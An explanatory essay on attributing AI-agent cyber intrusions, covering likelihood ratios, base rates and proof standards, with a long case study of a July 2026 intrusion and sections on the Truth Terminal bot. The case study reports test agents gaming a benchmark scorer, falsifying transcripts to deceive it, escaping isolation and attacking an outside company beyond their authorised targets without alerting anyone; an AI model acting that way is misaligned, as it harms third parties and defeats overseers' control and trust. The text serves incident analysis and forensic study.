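Hugging Face had an obvious motive to blame an unusually capable attacker in July 2026, and it was right to do so. Some suspected Anthropic of marketing its model, but that did not show that its report was wrong. In November 2025 TechRadar still thought AI was unlikely to complete strings of complex tasks without human input, but a year later Google had found a system that ran attacks from end to end. Google's finding does not confirm Anthropic's percentage, but anyone who had dismissed the whole report because of Anthropic's interests would have been badly prepared. The MIT paper failed because its authors could not support their number, not because two of them worked for a vendor.

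A source's motive matters when its claim is the only evidence, and much less when others can examine the evidence for themselves. Suppose a vendor would call an attack autonomous in 90% of cases where it was and 60% of cases where it wasn't. Its announcement then multiplies the odds of autonomy by only 1.5 (0.9/0.6). A company embarrassed by the same finding might admit it in 50% of true cases and only 5% of false ones, so its admission multiplies the odds by 10. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real difference between the two sources.

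### How to check an interested party's claim

Investigators can start by looking for statements that go against the speaker's interest. The Nightingale researchers would have had a bigger story if the wiki agents had also attacked Hugging Face, but they wrote that the two groups were probably distinct. DeBolt, whose company Intel 471 sells threat intelligence, reports only limited evidence of consistently successful, fully autonomous intrusions. His article still partly promotes the company's business, because it goes on to recommend collecting intelligence on attackers' AI.

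It can be hard to tell whether a statement serves the interests of the company making it. Anthropic admitted that Claude had invented some of its findings during the GTG-1002 campaign, which could put off customers. But it added that such errors remain an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which might reassure a regulator. The admission is therefore better evidence that Claude was unreliable than that Anthropic was impartial.

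Released evidence is a better reason to trust an account than a candid tone. The Nightingale researchers rebuilt the deleted wiki pages and published the agents' posts for anyone to download, with personal details removed. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's account of the July attack contains code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost all text and omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents, which is what outsiders most need.

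When a developer lets outsiders investigate, readers should find out who set the limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. Their findings about July deserve considerable trust, but they cannot establish what happened in May, which was outside the period OpenAI chose.

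A claim is most convincing when a party with opposite interests confirms it. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither the victim nor the developer gains much if the developer is wrongly blamed for an attack.

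Hugging Face could do the same for the disputed uploads of 13 May, since the files went to its servers. Claims Journal reported that the company did not respond to a request for comment. Hugging Face had recently agreed to be bought by the chipmaker Nvidia, and may not have wanted news of another intrusion attempt.

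## Combining the evidence and stating how sure one is

An intruder's speed may suggest a script, its reactions a person, and the developer's records an agent. To combine such evidence, investigators can list the possible explanations and ask how well each one predicts what they found. Four explanations cover most cases:

1. Person at the keyboard: someone typed the commands live.
2. Script: conventional software ran commands that a person had prepared.
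3. Directed agent: an AI agent chose the steps, but a person chose the goal. That person may be the agent's owner or an outsider who hijacked it.
4. Undirected agent: an AI agent chose the steps and went beyond anything a person had told it to do.

*Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, requires an expert who evaluates findings to compare explanations that cannot both be true. Real intrusions often mix the four explanations, so the comparison should cover one stretch of activity at a time.

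### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood of a finding is the probability of seeing it if a given explanation is true. Dividing the likelihood under one explanation by the likelihood under another gives a likelihood ratio. If a pattern appears in 40% of intrusions by agents and 2% of intrusions by people, the ratio is 20 in favour of an agent. A pattern equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way, however strange it looks.

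The ratio shows how far to change an opinion, but the result also depends on the opinion beforehand:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The vast majority of experts in forensic inference and statistics consider likelihood ratios the logically correct way to evaluate evidence, according to *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025).

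### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company finds an intruder in its network. Based on earlier intrusions, the investigator initially assigns a 60% chance to a person at the keyboard, 35% to a script, 4.9% to a directed agent and 0.1% to an undirected one. The investigator then finds in the logs that the intruder carried out separate actions at a rate no person could sustain and reacted intelligently to errors nobody could have foreseen.

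| | Person | Script | Directed agent | Undirected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability (%) | 60 | 35 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of the superhuman rate | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the intelligent reactions | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product of the three rows | 0.054 | 0.175 | 2.205 | 0.045 |
| Probability after both signs | 2% | 7% | 89% | 2% |

The investigator gets the last row by dividing each product by the sum of all four, 2.479. Based on the rate alone, a script would have been the best explanation, at 87%. But the reactions are strong evidence against a script, which makes the directed agent much more likely than the other explanations.

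The directed agent is still 49 times as likely as the undirected one, as it was at the start (4.9/0.1). The ratio has not changed because both kinds of agent are equally likely to be fast and to react well, and more commands of the same kind would not change it either. Evidence about how the steps were carried out can show that an agent did them, but not who chose the goal.

The figure of 49 therefore comes entirely from the investigator's starting assumption. Someone who knew that the traffic came from an AI company's test systems might reasonably have started by treating the two kinds of agent as equally likely, and the same logs would not have changed that.

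The investigator needs evidence that is more probable under one kind of agent than the other. Suppose the developer finds the intruder's commands in the records of an agent's session, and no instruction in those records covers the target. The likelihood of this finding might be 0.5 for an undirected agent, since its records could be incomplete or its task too vague to judge. It might be 0.001 for a directed agent, because the real instruction would have to be somewhere the developer could not see. It might also be 0.001 for a person or a script, because the developer must then have matched the wrong session.

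Multiplying again raises the probability of an undirected agent to about 90% and lowers that of a directed agent to about 9%. The new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 500 (0.5/0.001), which turns odds of 49 to 1 against the undirected agent into about 10 to 1 in its favour. Records like these settled the Hugging Face case.

### How fragile the answer is

The conclusion depends heavily on the 0.001 probability that a directed agent would leave records this innocent. A person might have given the real instruction through another company's model, or in a file that never reached the developer. If 5% of directed agents would leave equally innocent records, the probability that the agent was undirected falls from 90% to 17%. The two kinds of agent become equally likely at about 1%.

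Nobody can estimate such a number to within one percentage point from experience alone. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how often particular features occur in people's writing and were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. They also note criticism of likelihood ratios that experts assign by judgement without testing them against real data. No suitable collection of solved cases exists for undirected agents, so investigators can only use judgement for now.

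Rid and Buchanan argue that no purely technical routine can calculate or quantify attribution, and that formal models can hide a lack of insight behind false precision. This is a good reason not to report a probability of 90.2%. But the calculation is still useful because it identifies the assumption that matters most. In this example, an investigator with one day left should check whether the developer's records are complete rather than measure the intruder's speed more carefully.

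### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying likelihoods, as in the table, is correct only if the signs are independent once we assume a particular explanation. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* illustrates this with radar. If several radars each detect a target in the same place with low confidence, they are unlikely to all be wrong, provided they operate independently. But if they all received the same faulty signal, the detections after the first would add nothing.

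Many signs of AI share a cause. For example, section headers, comments that explain the obvious and tidy summaries may all appear because a language model wrote the text. Suppose every agent leaves all three signs. Of every ten human intruders, one runs scripts from a chatbot and also leaves all three, and the other nine leave none. Each sign is then ten times as common among agents as among people. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1,000, but the correct ratio for all three together is still 10, because anyone who leaves one sign leaves the others.

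The difference can reverse a conclusion. If the chance of an agent was 5% beforehand, a ratio of 10 raises it to about 34%, while the mistaken ratio of 1,000 raises it to 98%.

Signs are often partly related, and nobody has measured by how much. A cautious investigator can group signs that share a cause and count only the strongest in each group. This may lose some information, but it prevents a long list of similar signs from producing unjustified certainty. Sources that repeat a single report can be grouped in the same way.

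### Why most alarms for a rare intruder are false

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is. A detector might catch 90% of intrusions by undirected agents and wrongly flag only 1% of other intrusions. If undirected agents account for 0.1% of intrusions, as at the start of the worked example, they are involved in 10 out of 10,000. The detector catches nine of those but also flags about 100 of the other 9,990, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 of the other intrusions.

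Axelsson (1999) found the same problem in ordinary intrusion detection, where the system must pick a few attacks out of a huge number of innocent events. Under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate had to be around one in 100,000 for alarms to be trustworthy, which Axelsson thought might be unattainable. The problem also affects honeypots, since Palisade's honeypot recorded only about one possible agent per million attempts.

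The detector can still be useful. An alarm raises the chance of an undirected agent from 0.1% to about 8%. That may well justify asking a developer to search its records, but it does not justify announcing that an AI has gone rogue.

A related error is to confuse a likelihood ratio with the odds that an explanation is true. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. In the worked example, an undirected agent is 500 times as likely as a person to produce the superhuman rate. But a person was 600 times as likely as an undirected agent to begin with, so after that sign alone, a person is still slightly more likely. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends that experts include a sentence in their reports warning readers about this mistake.

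### Separate questions need separate answers

Rid and Buchanan divide the attribution of cyber attacks into a tactical level (how the intruder got in and what tools it used), an operational level (how the attack as a whole was organised, and the attacker's profile) and a strategic level (who was responsible, and why). Uncertainty tends to increase from the tactical level to the strategic.

Lin separates the machine an attack came from, the person who pressed the keys and the party ultimately responsible. AI agents complicate the second, because there may be no such person. In 2016 Lin already noted that the perpetrator could be a program someone had set to run autonomously. He also described how a subordinate might act on a leader's general wishes and go further than the leader wanted, which makes it unclear how responsibility is divided between them. The same problem arises when an agent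 interprets a vague task too aggressively. In that case, an investigator should describe the vague instruction rather than force the case into "directed" or "undirected".

The Forensic Science Regulator's levels are useful here because they were designed to stop experts from claiming too much. A source-level question might be whether a fibre came from a particular coat, an activity-level question whether the wearer struck someone, and an offence-level question whether this was a crime. The guidance suggests that experts specify which levels their findings do not cover. For an AI intrusion, a report following this guidance would state that its findings from the logs do not cover intent.

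### Words for confidence

Both the probability of a conclusion and the confidence in it matter. Confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are, so it can be low even when the probability is high. In the worked example, the probability of an undirected agent is 90%, but a small change in one uncertain number would lower it to 17%, so confidence in it should be low.

American intelligence agencies use standard phrases for probability and for confidence. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* lists their terms for probability, from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly", and explains that analysts must not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. High confidence does not mean certainty, but in the definitions that Lin quotes it generally requires high-quality information or an issue that allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that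 the information is credible and plausible but not well enough corroborated, and low confidence means that it is questionable or fragmentary. Sophos, a security company, also requires its analysts to have few gaps in their information and to have found little potential for deception before they claim high confidence.

Words alone can mislead because people interpret them differently. In one scale that Morrison and colleagues reproduce, a likelihood ratio of 500 is only "moderately strong support", though many readers would consider it overwhelming evidence. They reviewed 17 papers and could not establish which format non-experts understand best. It therefore makes sense to give both a phrase and a rough number, and to explain where the number came from.

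Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, found that the states it studied gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of their public accusations.

A finding for the invented case could look like this, with one version based on the victim's logs and another after the developer has supplied its records:

| | Victim's logs only | With the developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | An AI agent very likely chose and carried out the steps (about 91%). | An AI agent almost certainly chose and carried out the steps (about 99%). |
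| Origin of intent | The logs do not address this. Experience of earlier cases suggests that a person chose the target. | The agent very likely chose the target itself (about 90%), if the records are complete. |
| Confidence | Moderate on execution, because only one organisation's logs support it. Low on intent. | High on execution, because two organisations' records agree. Low on intent, because a single hidden instruction would reverse the finding. |
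| Missing evidence | The agent's instructions, the machine that ran its harness, and payment records. | The operator's other accounts, the machine that ran the harness, and any outside text that the agent read. |

The finding should also name the best remaining alternative. Mandiant did this when it linked the hacking group APT1 to a Chinese military unit. According to Lin, Mandiant had high confidence in the link but acknowledged that another secret, well-resourced organisation might have run the same kind of campaign from just outside the unit's gates. Readers could then judge how plausible that was. In the invented case, the alternative is that a person gave the agent its target through a channel nobody has examined.

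### How much proof is enough

The proof required should depend on the harm a mistake would do. Acting makes sense when the probability of being right exceeds *w*/(*w* + *b*), where *w* is the harm of acting against the wrong party and *b* is the harm of failing to act against the right one. If leaving an attacker connected would do nine times as much harm as wrongly suspending an account for a day, suspension is justified when the probability is above 10%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, conviction requires a probability of about 91%. Courts do not calculate their standards this way, but the formula helps explain why the standards differ.

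#### A suspended account

A provider can act to stop an attack once it has good reason to think that an account is involved, even if it doesn't know whether a person or an AI is behind the attack. In Lin's example, an attack passes through the hijacked computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. The administrator of the system under attack has reason to block her computer at once, although she has done nothing wrong.

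The holder of a suspended account may have had their key stolen. A provider can therefore impose a short suspension on fairly weak evidence if the holder can appeal quickly, but it should not ban an account permanently unless the holder was at least more likely than not responsible for the misuse. Before a ban, the provider would also need to consider intent, because a customer whose agent went beyond the harmless task it was given may deserve a warning and tighter limits instead.

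#### A prosecution

Prosecutors have to connect the act to a particular person. In the United States they can bring charges on probable cause, a fairly low standard, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The 89% for a directed agent in the worked example would not be enough, even if investigators knew who owned the agent, because all the evidence so far concerns how the break-in was carried out. The defendant could say that the agent had chosen the target, and the logs would contain no evidence against this. If the charge requires proof that the defendant intended the break-in, prosecutors need evidence of the instructions, or of later conduct such as selling the stolen data.

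The expert witness should also leave guilt to the court, since under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance experts should not claim to decide legal questions such as recklessness or dishonesty. An expert can testify that the agent ran certain commands and that its recorded instructions did not mention the victim, but the judge or jury decides whether the defendant was reckless to leave it running.

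#### A public accusation

A public accusation can do lasting damage even if the accuser later withdraws it. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) describes a prevailing view that the required proof should rise with the severity of a state's response. It lists four standards that lawyers use, from lowest to highest: prima facie evidence, which is enough unless somebody rebuts it; preponderance of the evidence; clear and convincing evidence; and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

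The European and Chinese members of the group disagreed about what standard applies outside a courtroom. The Europeans noted that international law sets no specific standard there, and that a state that retaliates based on a mistaken attribution itself risks breaking the law. The Chinese members argued that states should still meet some threshold before retaliating, although they were unsure whether anyone could define it clearly. They also warned that accusations without published evidence are more likely to be wrong.

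According to Chen and colleagues, no country that has set out its legal position has said that the law requires it to publish its evidence. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2020) argues that the law should require a government that publicly accuses another to provide enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. This is a sensible test for accusations about AI too. A government that accuses another of directing an AI agent should release some evidence of the direction, such as the instructions or something connecting them to whoever wrote them, and not only logs showing that the attack was fast. A claim that the agent acted alone needs equally good evidence, since it may clear someone who ordered the attack.

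The accuser may be unable to get that evidence if the developer refuses to share it. The International Court of Justice addressed a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, holding that a state could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the direct proof lay in territory under another state's exclusive control. Lin quotes the court's condition that the facts must be linked and lead logically to a single conclusion. Logs that fit both a directed and an undirected agent do not meet that condition, however many there are. The developer's refusal adds little, because with either kind of agent it could have other reasons to refuse, such as protecting customers' privacy or preparing for a lawsuit.

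## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, worked through

From 16 to 20 July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken into its systems but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face and the agent's developer have since published what they found and when, so the case shows how much an investigator could learn from each kind of evidence.

### What Hugging Face could see

The intruder got in with a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face shut it out on Monday 13 July and announced three days later that an autonomous agent system had run the intrusion, using an unknown model.

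Hugging Face had evidence from both sides of the attack, which few victims have so early. Its own logs showed an intruder that worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and exchanged commands and results through ordinary public websites. While stopping the attack, the company also recovered some of the agents' logs from their base, an outside sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. It matched the commands in those logs with the effects on its own systems.

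Hugging Face published its full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and Schneier reproduces its summary. It covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked requests to analyse the logs, which were full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face analysed them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines.

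The number of actions is weaker evidence of AI than it looks, because a few people with prepared tools could keep up the pace. The intruder averaged one action every 22 seconds over the whole period. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions fell on Saturday 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. The intruder's response to failure is better evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and Hugging Face stressed how quickly agents can replace a failed approach. The pointless commands and invented input that responders noticed also suggest agents.

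Hugging Face had much less evidence of who had chosen the target, but it wrote as though a person had. It referred to "the attacker's agents" and suggested that they ran on either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no safeguards. In either case, somebody would have picked a model and sent it to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, a day before OpenAI came forward, also referred to the attacker's agents.

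### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. OpenAI already had records of the attack in its systems, but nobody there had connected them with Hugging Face.

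On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving Artifactory, the internal store from which its test agents downloaded software. OpenAI writes that there was no sign of a link with Hugging Face at the time. Staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. They also found that agents had been keeping files in an account on a platform run by another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

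Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the Organization 1 account. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

The matching credentials were the weakest of these links. Two intruders can hold the same stolen credentials, and these agents had started with credentials that anyone could find online. OpenAI's report treats this match as showing only that a connection is possible. The server name and the account are much harder to explain as coincidence.

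Even all three together show only that the intruder had used OpenAI's systems. A criminal who had broken into those systems and attacked Hugging Face from there could have left the same traces. The best evidence against this is the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, which show the agents finding, sharing and using the credentials.

### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Wijk and colleagues reviewed the transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They report that the instructions allowed the agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail, but they do not reproduce the instructions.

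In some of the tasks, it was impossible to get the flag by using the intended flaw. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to pass and discovered one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it.

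This search led them to Hugging Face. On 9 July, one agent noticed a restricted dataset there containing records of another model taking a similar test. Another agent found valid Hugging Face credentials the next day. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on one of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others joined in.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as wanting credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. Most had more than one reason. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main reason for about 30.

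The agents could already calculate their flags, and most were looking for a way to use them without failing the check they expected. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. The usual account is simpler. Hugging Face inferred that the intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a model hacking the place that held the answer key.

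Some agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another continued anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A third concluded that the activity was malicious and did not take part. The reviewers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one.

This evidence of purpose has weaknesses beyond the limits that OpenAI set on the review. The three reviewers couldn't read all of the long transcripts themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they had no time to check its classification of motives carefully. The 100 agents were also joining an attack that others had started, so their reasons may differ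 from those of the first few. A model's written reasoning may also leave out part of what led to its choices.

The agents falsified commands and results in their transcripts to deceive the scorer. This is a limited problem here because most of the evidence of purpose is in their written reasoning, which they showed little interest in altering. Their messages to one another are a second record, and much of that discussion before the attack was also about fooling the scorer.

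### Who chose what, and who is responsible

There is little doubt that AI agents executed the attack autonomously. They chose the steps, divided up the work and carried it out, and there is no sign that a person directed or approved any part of the attack.

The intent came partly from people, who chose the test and the programs to attack in it, and partly from the agents, who chose Hugging Face. This is the fourth grade of human involvement, a harmless task that turned harmful. But the task was harmless only because the targets were practice programs. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something, so attacking Hugging Face was a smaller departure from their task than it would have been for an agent asked to fill in a spreadsheet.

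The agents' choice of target does not clear the people who ran the test. Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect, because Robert Morris released his program onto the internet deliberately, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents off it. But several of OpenAI's decisions made an attack more likely:

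- It ran the test with some safeguards off, in order to measure the most its models could do.
- It had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and had unintentionally rewarded it for cheating on some training tasks.
- It used a test in which no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.
- On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious scanning of the research network to ExploitGym agents that were passing messages through Artifactory. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
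- On 5 July, its staff found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They blocked the routes they knew of, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of events, and says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Given what staff had found on 27 June and 5 July, another breakout seems to have been foreseeable, though nobody could have been expected to guess that the agents would choose Hugging Face.

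OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that human choices made a large difference. In preliminary tests, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. An investigator can therefore conclude that the agents chose the target and still hold OpenAI responsible for the conditions in which they chose it.

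### How the victim's finding held up

Hugging Face was right about execution, as OpenAI's records later confirmed. It was also right that the models were running without their usual safeguards, although it did not consider that their developer might have turned the safeguards off. Its impression that the agents used a security-research harness was close to the truth, but this may have been partly luck, because the sandbox the agents had taken over was running CyberGym, a hacking test much like ExploitGym.

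Hugging Face mistakenly assumed that an attacker had sent the agents. This was a reasonable guess in mid-July, since people had chosen the goals in earlier AI-run campaigns such as GTG-1002, but Hugging Face did not present it as a guess. The assumption may also have affected how it read the logs. It wrote of separating genuine damage from "decoy activity", which suggests an enemy trying to mislead its investigators. Some of this activity may have been failed attempts, since most of the agents' actions failed and they seldom wrote about hiding from people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, later said in Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

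The timing could also have misled investigators. Human intruders often attack at weekends, when fewer defenders are at work. Here the busiest day was a Saturday because the agents found a way in that morning, four days after OpenAI resumed its tests. Activity fell by about half on Sunday 12 July because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC. The reviewers do not know why, but think something outside the agents shut them down. From the logs alone, the drop might have looked like human operators who had got what they wanted or stopped for the night.

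Hugging Face had some clues about the purpose. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. A thief with this much access would normally have taken more. Hugging Face's evidence also included the OpenAI server name, and some of the agents' earlier requests had come directly from an OpenAI server.

It is unclear how much of this Hugging Face had understood by 16 July, when it mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets". On 27 July, Hugging Face described the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test, but OpenAI had already explained what its agents were doing, so the two companies' accounts of the motive are not independent. The choice of datasets would not have shown whether a person directed the attack, because someone who wanted to inflate a model's test scores could have sent an agent to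 steal the same files.

As the victim, Hugging Face could not have learned what task the agents had, or whether a person had added an order to break in. It also could not have identified the main model from its style, because OpenAI had never released that model and no outside classifier could have been trained to recognise it. A classifier might still have detected a resemblance to OpenAI's other models.

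### If OpenAI had kept no records or said nothing

Even if OpenAI had recognised its agents and stayed silent, outsiders could have reconstructed much of what the agents did. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* describes malicious code that another public repository had captured automatically. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information on their evaluation and looked up flaws related to ExploitGym tasks.

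An investigator could have inferred from such traces that the intruder was taking ExploitGym or wanted its contents. But these researchers all published after OpenAI's admission, and clues are easier to recognise when the answer is known. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* warns that its conclusions about motives and attribution are more subjective than the rest. An investigator might also have had fewer traces to find. *Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack* says that AI companies had removed the traces of such attacks from the internet by the time the public heard of them.

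The server name would probably have led Hugging Face to OpenAI eventually. If OpenAI had refused to answer, at least three explanations would have remained: a test gone wrong, an employee directing the agents, and an outsider attacking from inside OpenAI's network.

Suppose instead that OpenAI had come forward but kept no transcripts. The credentials, the server name and the Organization 1 account would still have matched, because none of them depended on the transcripts. The agents' messages would have survived in Artifactory and been good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but they did not record the original instructions. Outsiders would have had to take OpenAI's word that no employee had suggested Hugging Face as a target.

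| Evidence available | Who carried out the steps | Who chose Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's logs and those from the outside sandbox | Almost certainly AI agents | Unknown, but earlier cases would suggest a person |
| The same logs and the server name, with OpenAI silent | Almost certainly AI agents | Unknown, with OpenAI's systems involved somehow |
| OpenAI's admission and the agents' messages, but no transcripts | Almost certainly OpenAI's agents | Probably the agents, if OpenAI's account of their instructions is true |
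| The admission, the messages and the transcripts | Almost certainly OpenAI's agents | Very likely the agents |

Many people who saw only the evidence in the first row would probably have concluded that a criminal group or a foreign state had sent the agents. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If OpenAI had stayed silent, a government could have accused another country of ordering an attack that nobody had ordered, and the logs would have contained no evidence against the accusation.

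## AI agents that act in public, such as Truth Terminal

Hugging Face wrongly assumed that a person had sent the agents that attacked it. When an AI agent has a public persona, such as its own social media account, people usually wonder whether a person is secretly running it. For such an account, the question of execution autonomy is who writes the posts and decides to publish them, and the question of the origin of intent is who chose the account's goals.

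### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Truth Terminal is a language model with an account on X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, had earlier put two copies of Claude into an endless automated conversation. Dodge writes in *Slop World* that the copies invented a religion based on "goatse", an obscene image that early internet users shared to shock each other.

In mid-2024 Ayrey trained a model on his own conversations with Claude, hoping to make a clone of himself that could keep talking to Claude. A mistake in his code oversampled the exchanges in which Claude had refused a request, so they made up most of the training data. The resulting model was crude, attention-seeking and fixated on goatse. Ayrey had not intended this personality, but it came from his choice of material and his error.

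The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen soon noticed the account and negotiated a grant with it in public. The bot asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". The Daily Dot reports that Andreessen sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000.

On 10 October 2024, somebody launched GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that traders who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it, until it wrote that it endorsed the token. GOAT's total market value rose from about $4,000 at launch to a peak of $1.3 billion.

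Ayrey had acknowledged that neither he nor Truth Terminal created GOAT, so Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* describes as fake news the claim, which many people believed, that an AI had launched its own currency. Truth Terminal did endorse the coin, but the idea came at least partly from traders who stood to profit from it.

### Who approved the posts and held the wallet

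Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call the bot autonomous and say it generates content independently. Ayrey's description was more modest. He said the bot's "tweets are its own", but according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, he filtered them before posting "to check for isms and infohazards", meaning prejudice and dangerous information. In a March 2025 profile, he still mentioned "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

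The model wrote the posts, but if Ayrey checked every one before it was published, the bot's publishing belonged to the first grade of human involvement, in which a person approves every action.

Ayrey also controlled the bot's money. Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot had any access to its bitcoin wallet, and noticed that whoever controlled the wallet had moved most of the grant through a series of other wallets. After GOAT took off, Ayrey said he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar entity, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He held 1.25 million GOAT, which other people had given him, and said he had not traded since the hype began because he knew too much about how the bot worked. He therefore approved the bot's posts while owning a token whose price depended on them, which is a reason to want records even if he behaved honestly.

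In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation through which the bot can enter into contracts with help from human custodians. Dodge describes this as a step towards legal personhood, but people still have to act on the bot's behalf. By then fans and scammers had sent it enough tokens to make it a multimillionaire on paper. Ayrey has also sold the bot's holdings of Fartcoin, another token its posts inspired. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, reports that he sold them privately, on condition that they be "held responsibly".

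### How choosing among drafts gives a person control

Ayrey could have greatly influenced the account without writing a word of it, by choosing which drafts to publish. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can produce many different drafts from the same prompt. If a bot praises a certain crypto token in 5% of its drafts, an operator who generates 60 drafts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one that does (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>).

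An operator can also steer the account only by rejecting drafts. Suppose 5% of drafts praise the token, and the operator publishes all of those but only a tenth of the others. Praise then makes up about 34% of posts (5/(5 + 9.5)). The effect may grow over time if the bot reads its old posts before writing new ones, because language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given.

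Analysing the style of the posts would not reveal any of this, because the model wrote them. An outsider would need to see the rejected drafts.

An operator who only selects from a model's drafts can't publish something the model never wrote. Someone who only removes an occasional slur has little effect on what the account is about. Neither Protos nor Dodge reports what share of the drafts Ayrey rejected, so it is unclear whether he acted more like a moderator or an editor with an agenda.

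### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million agent accounts, attracted worldwide attention in early 2026. Its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity.

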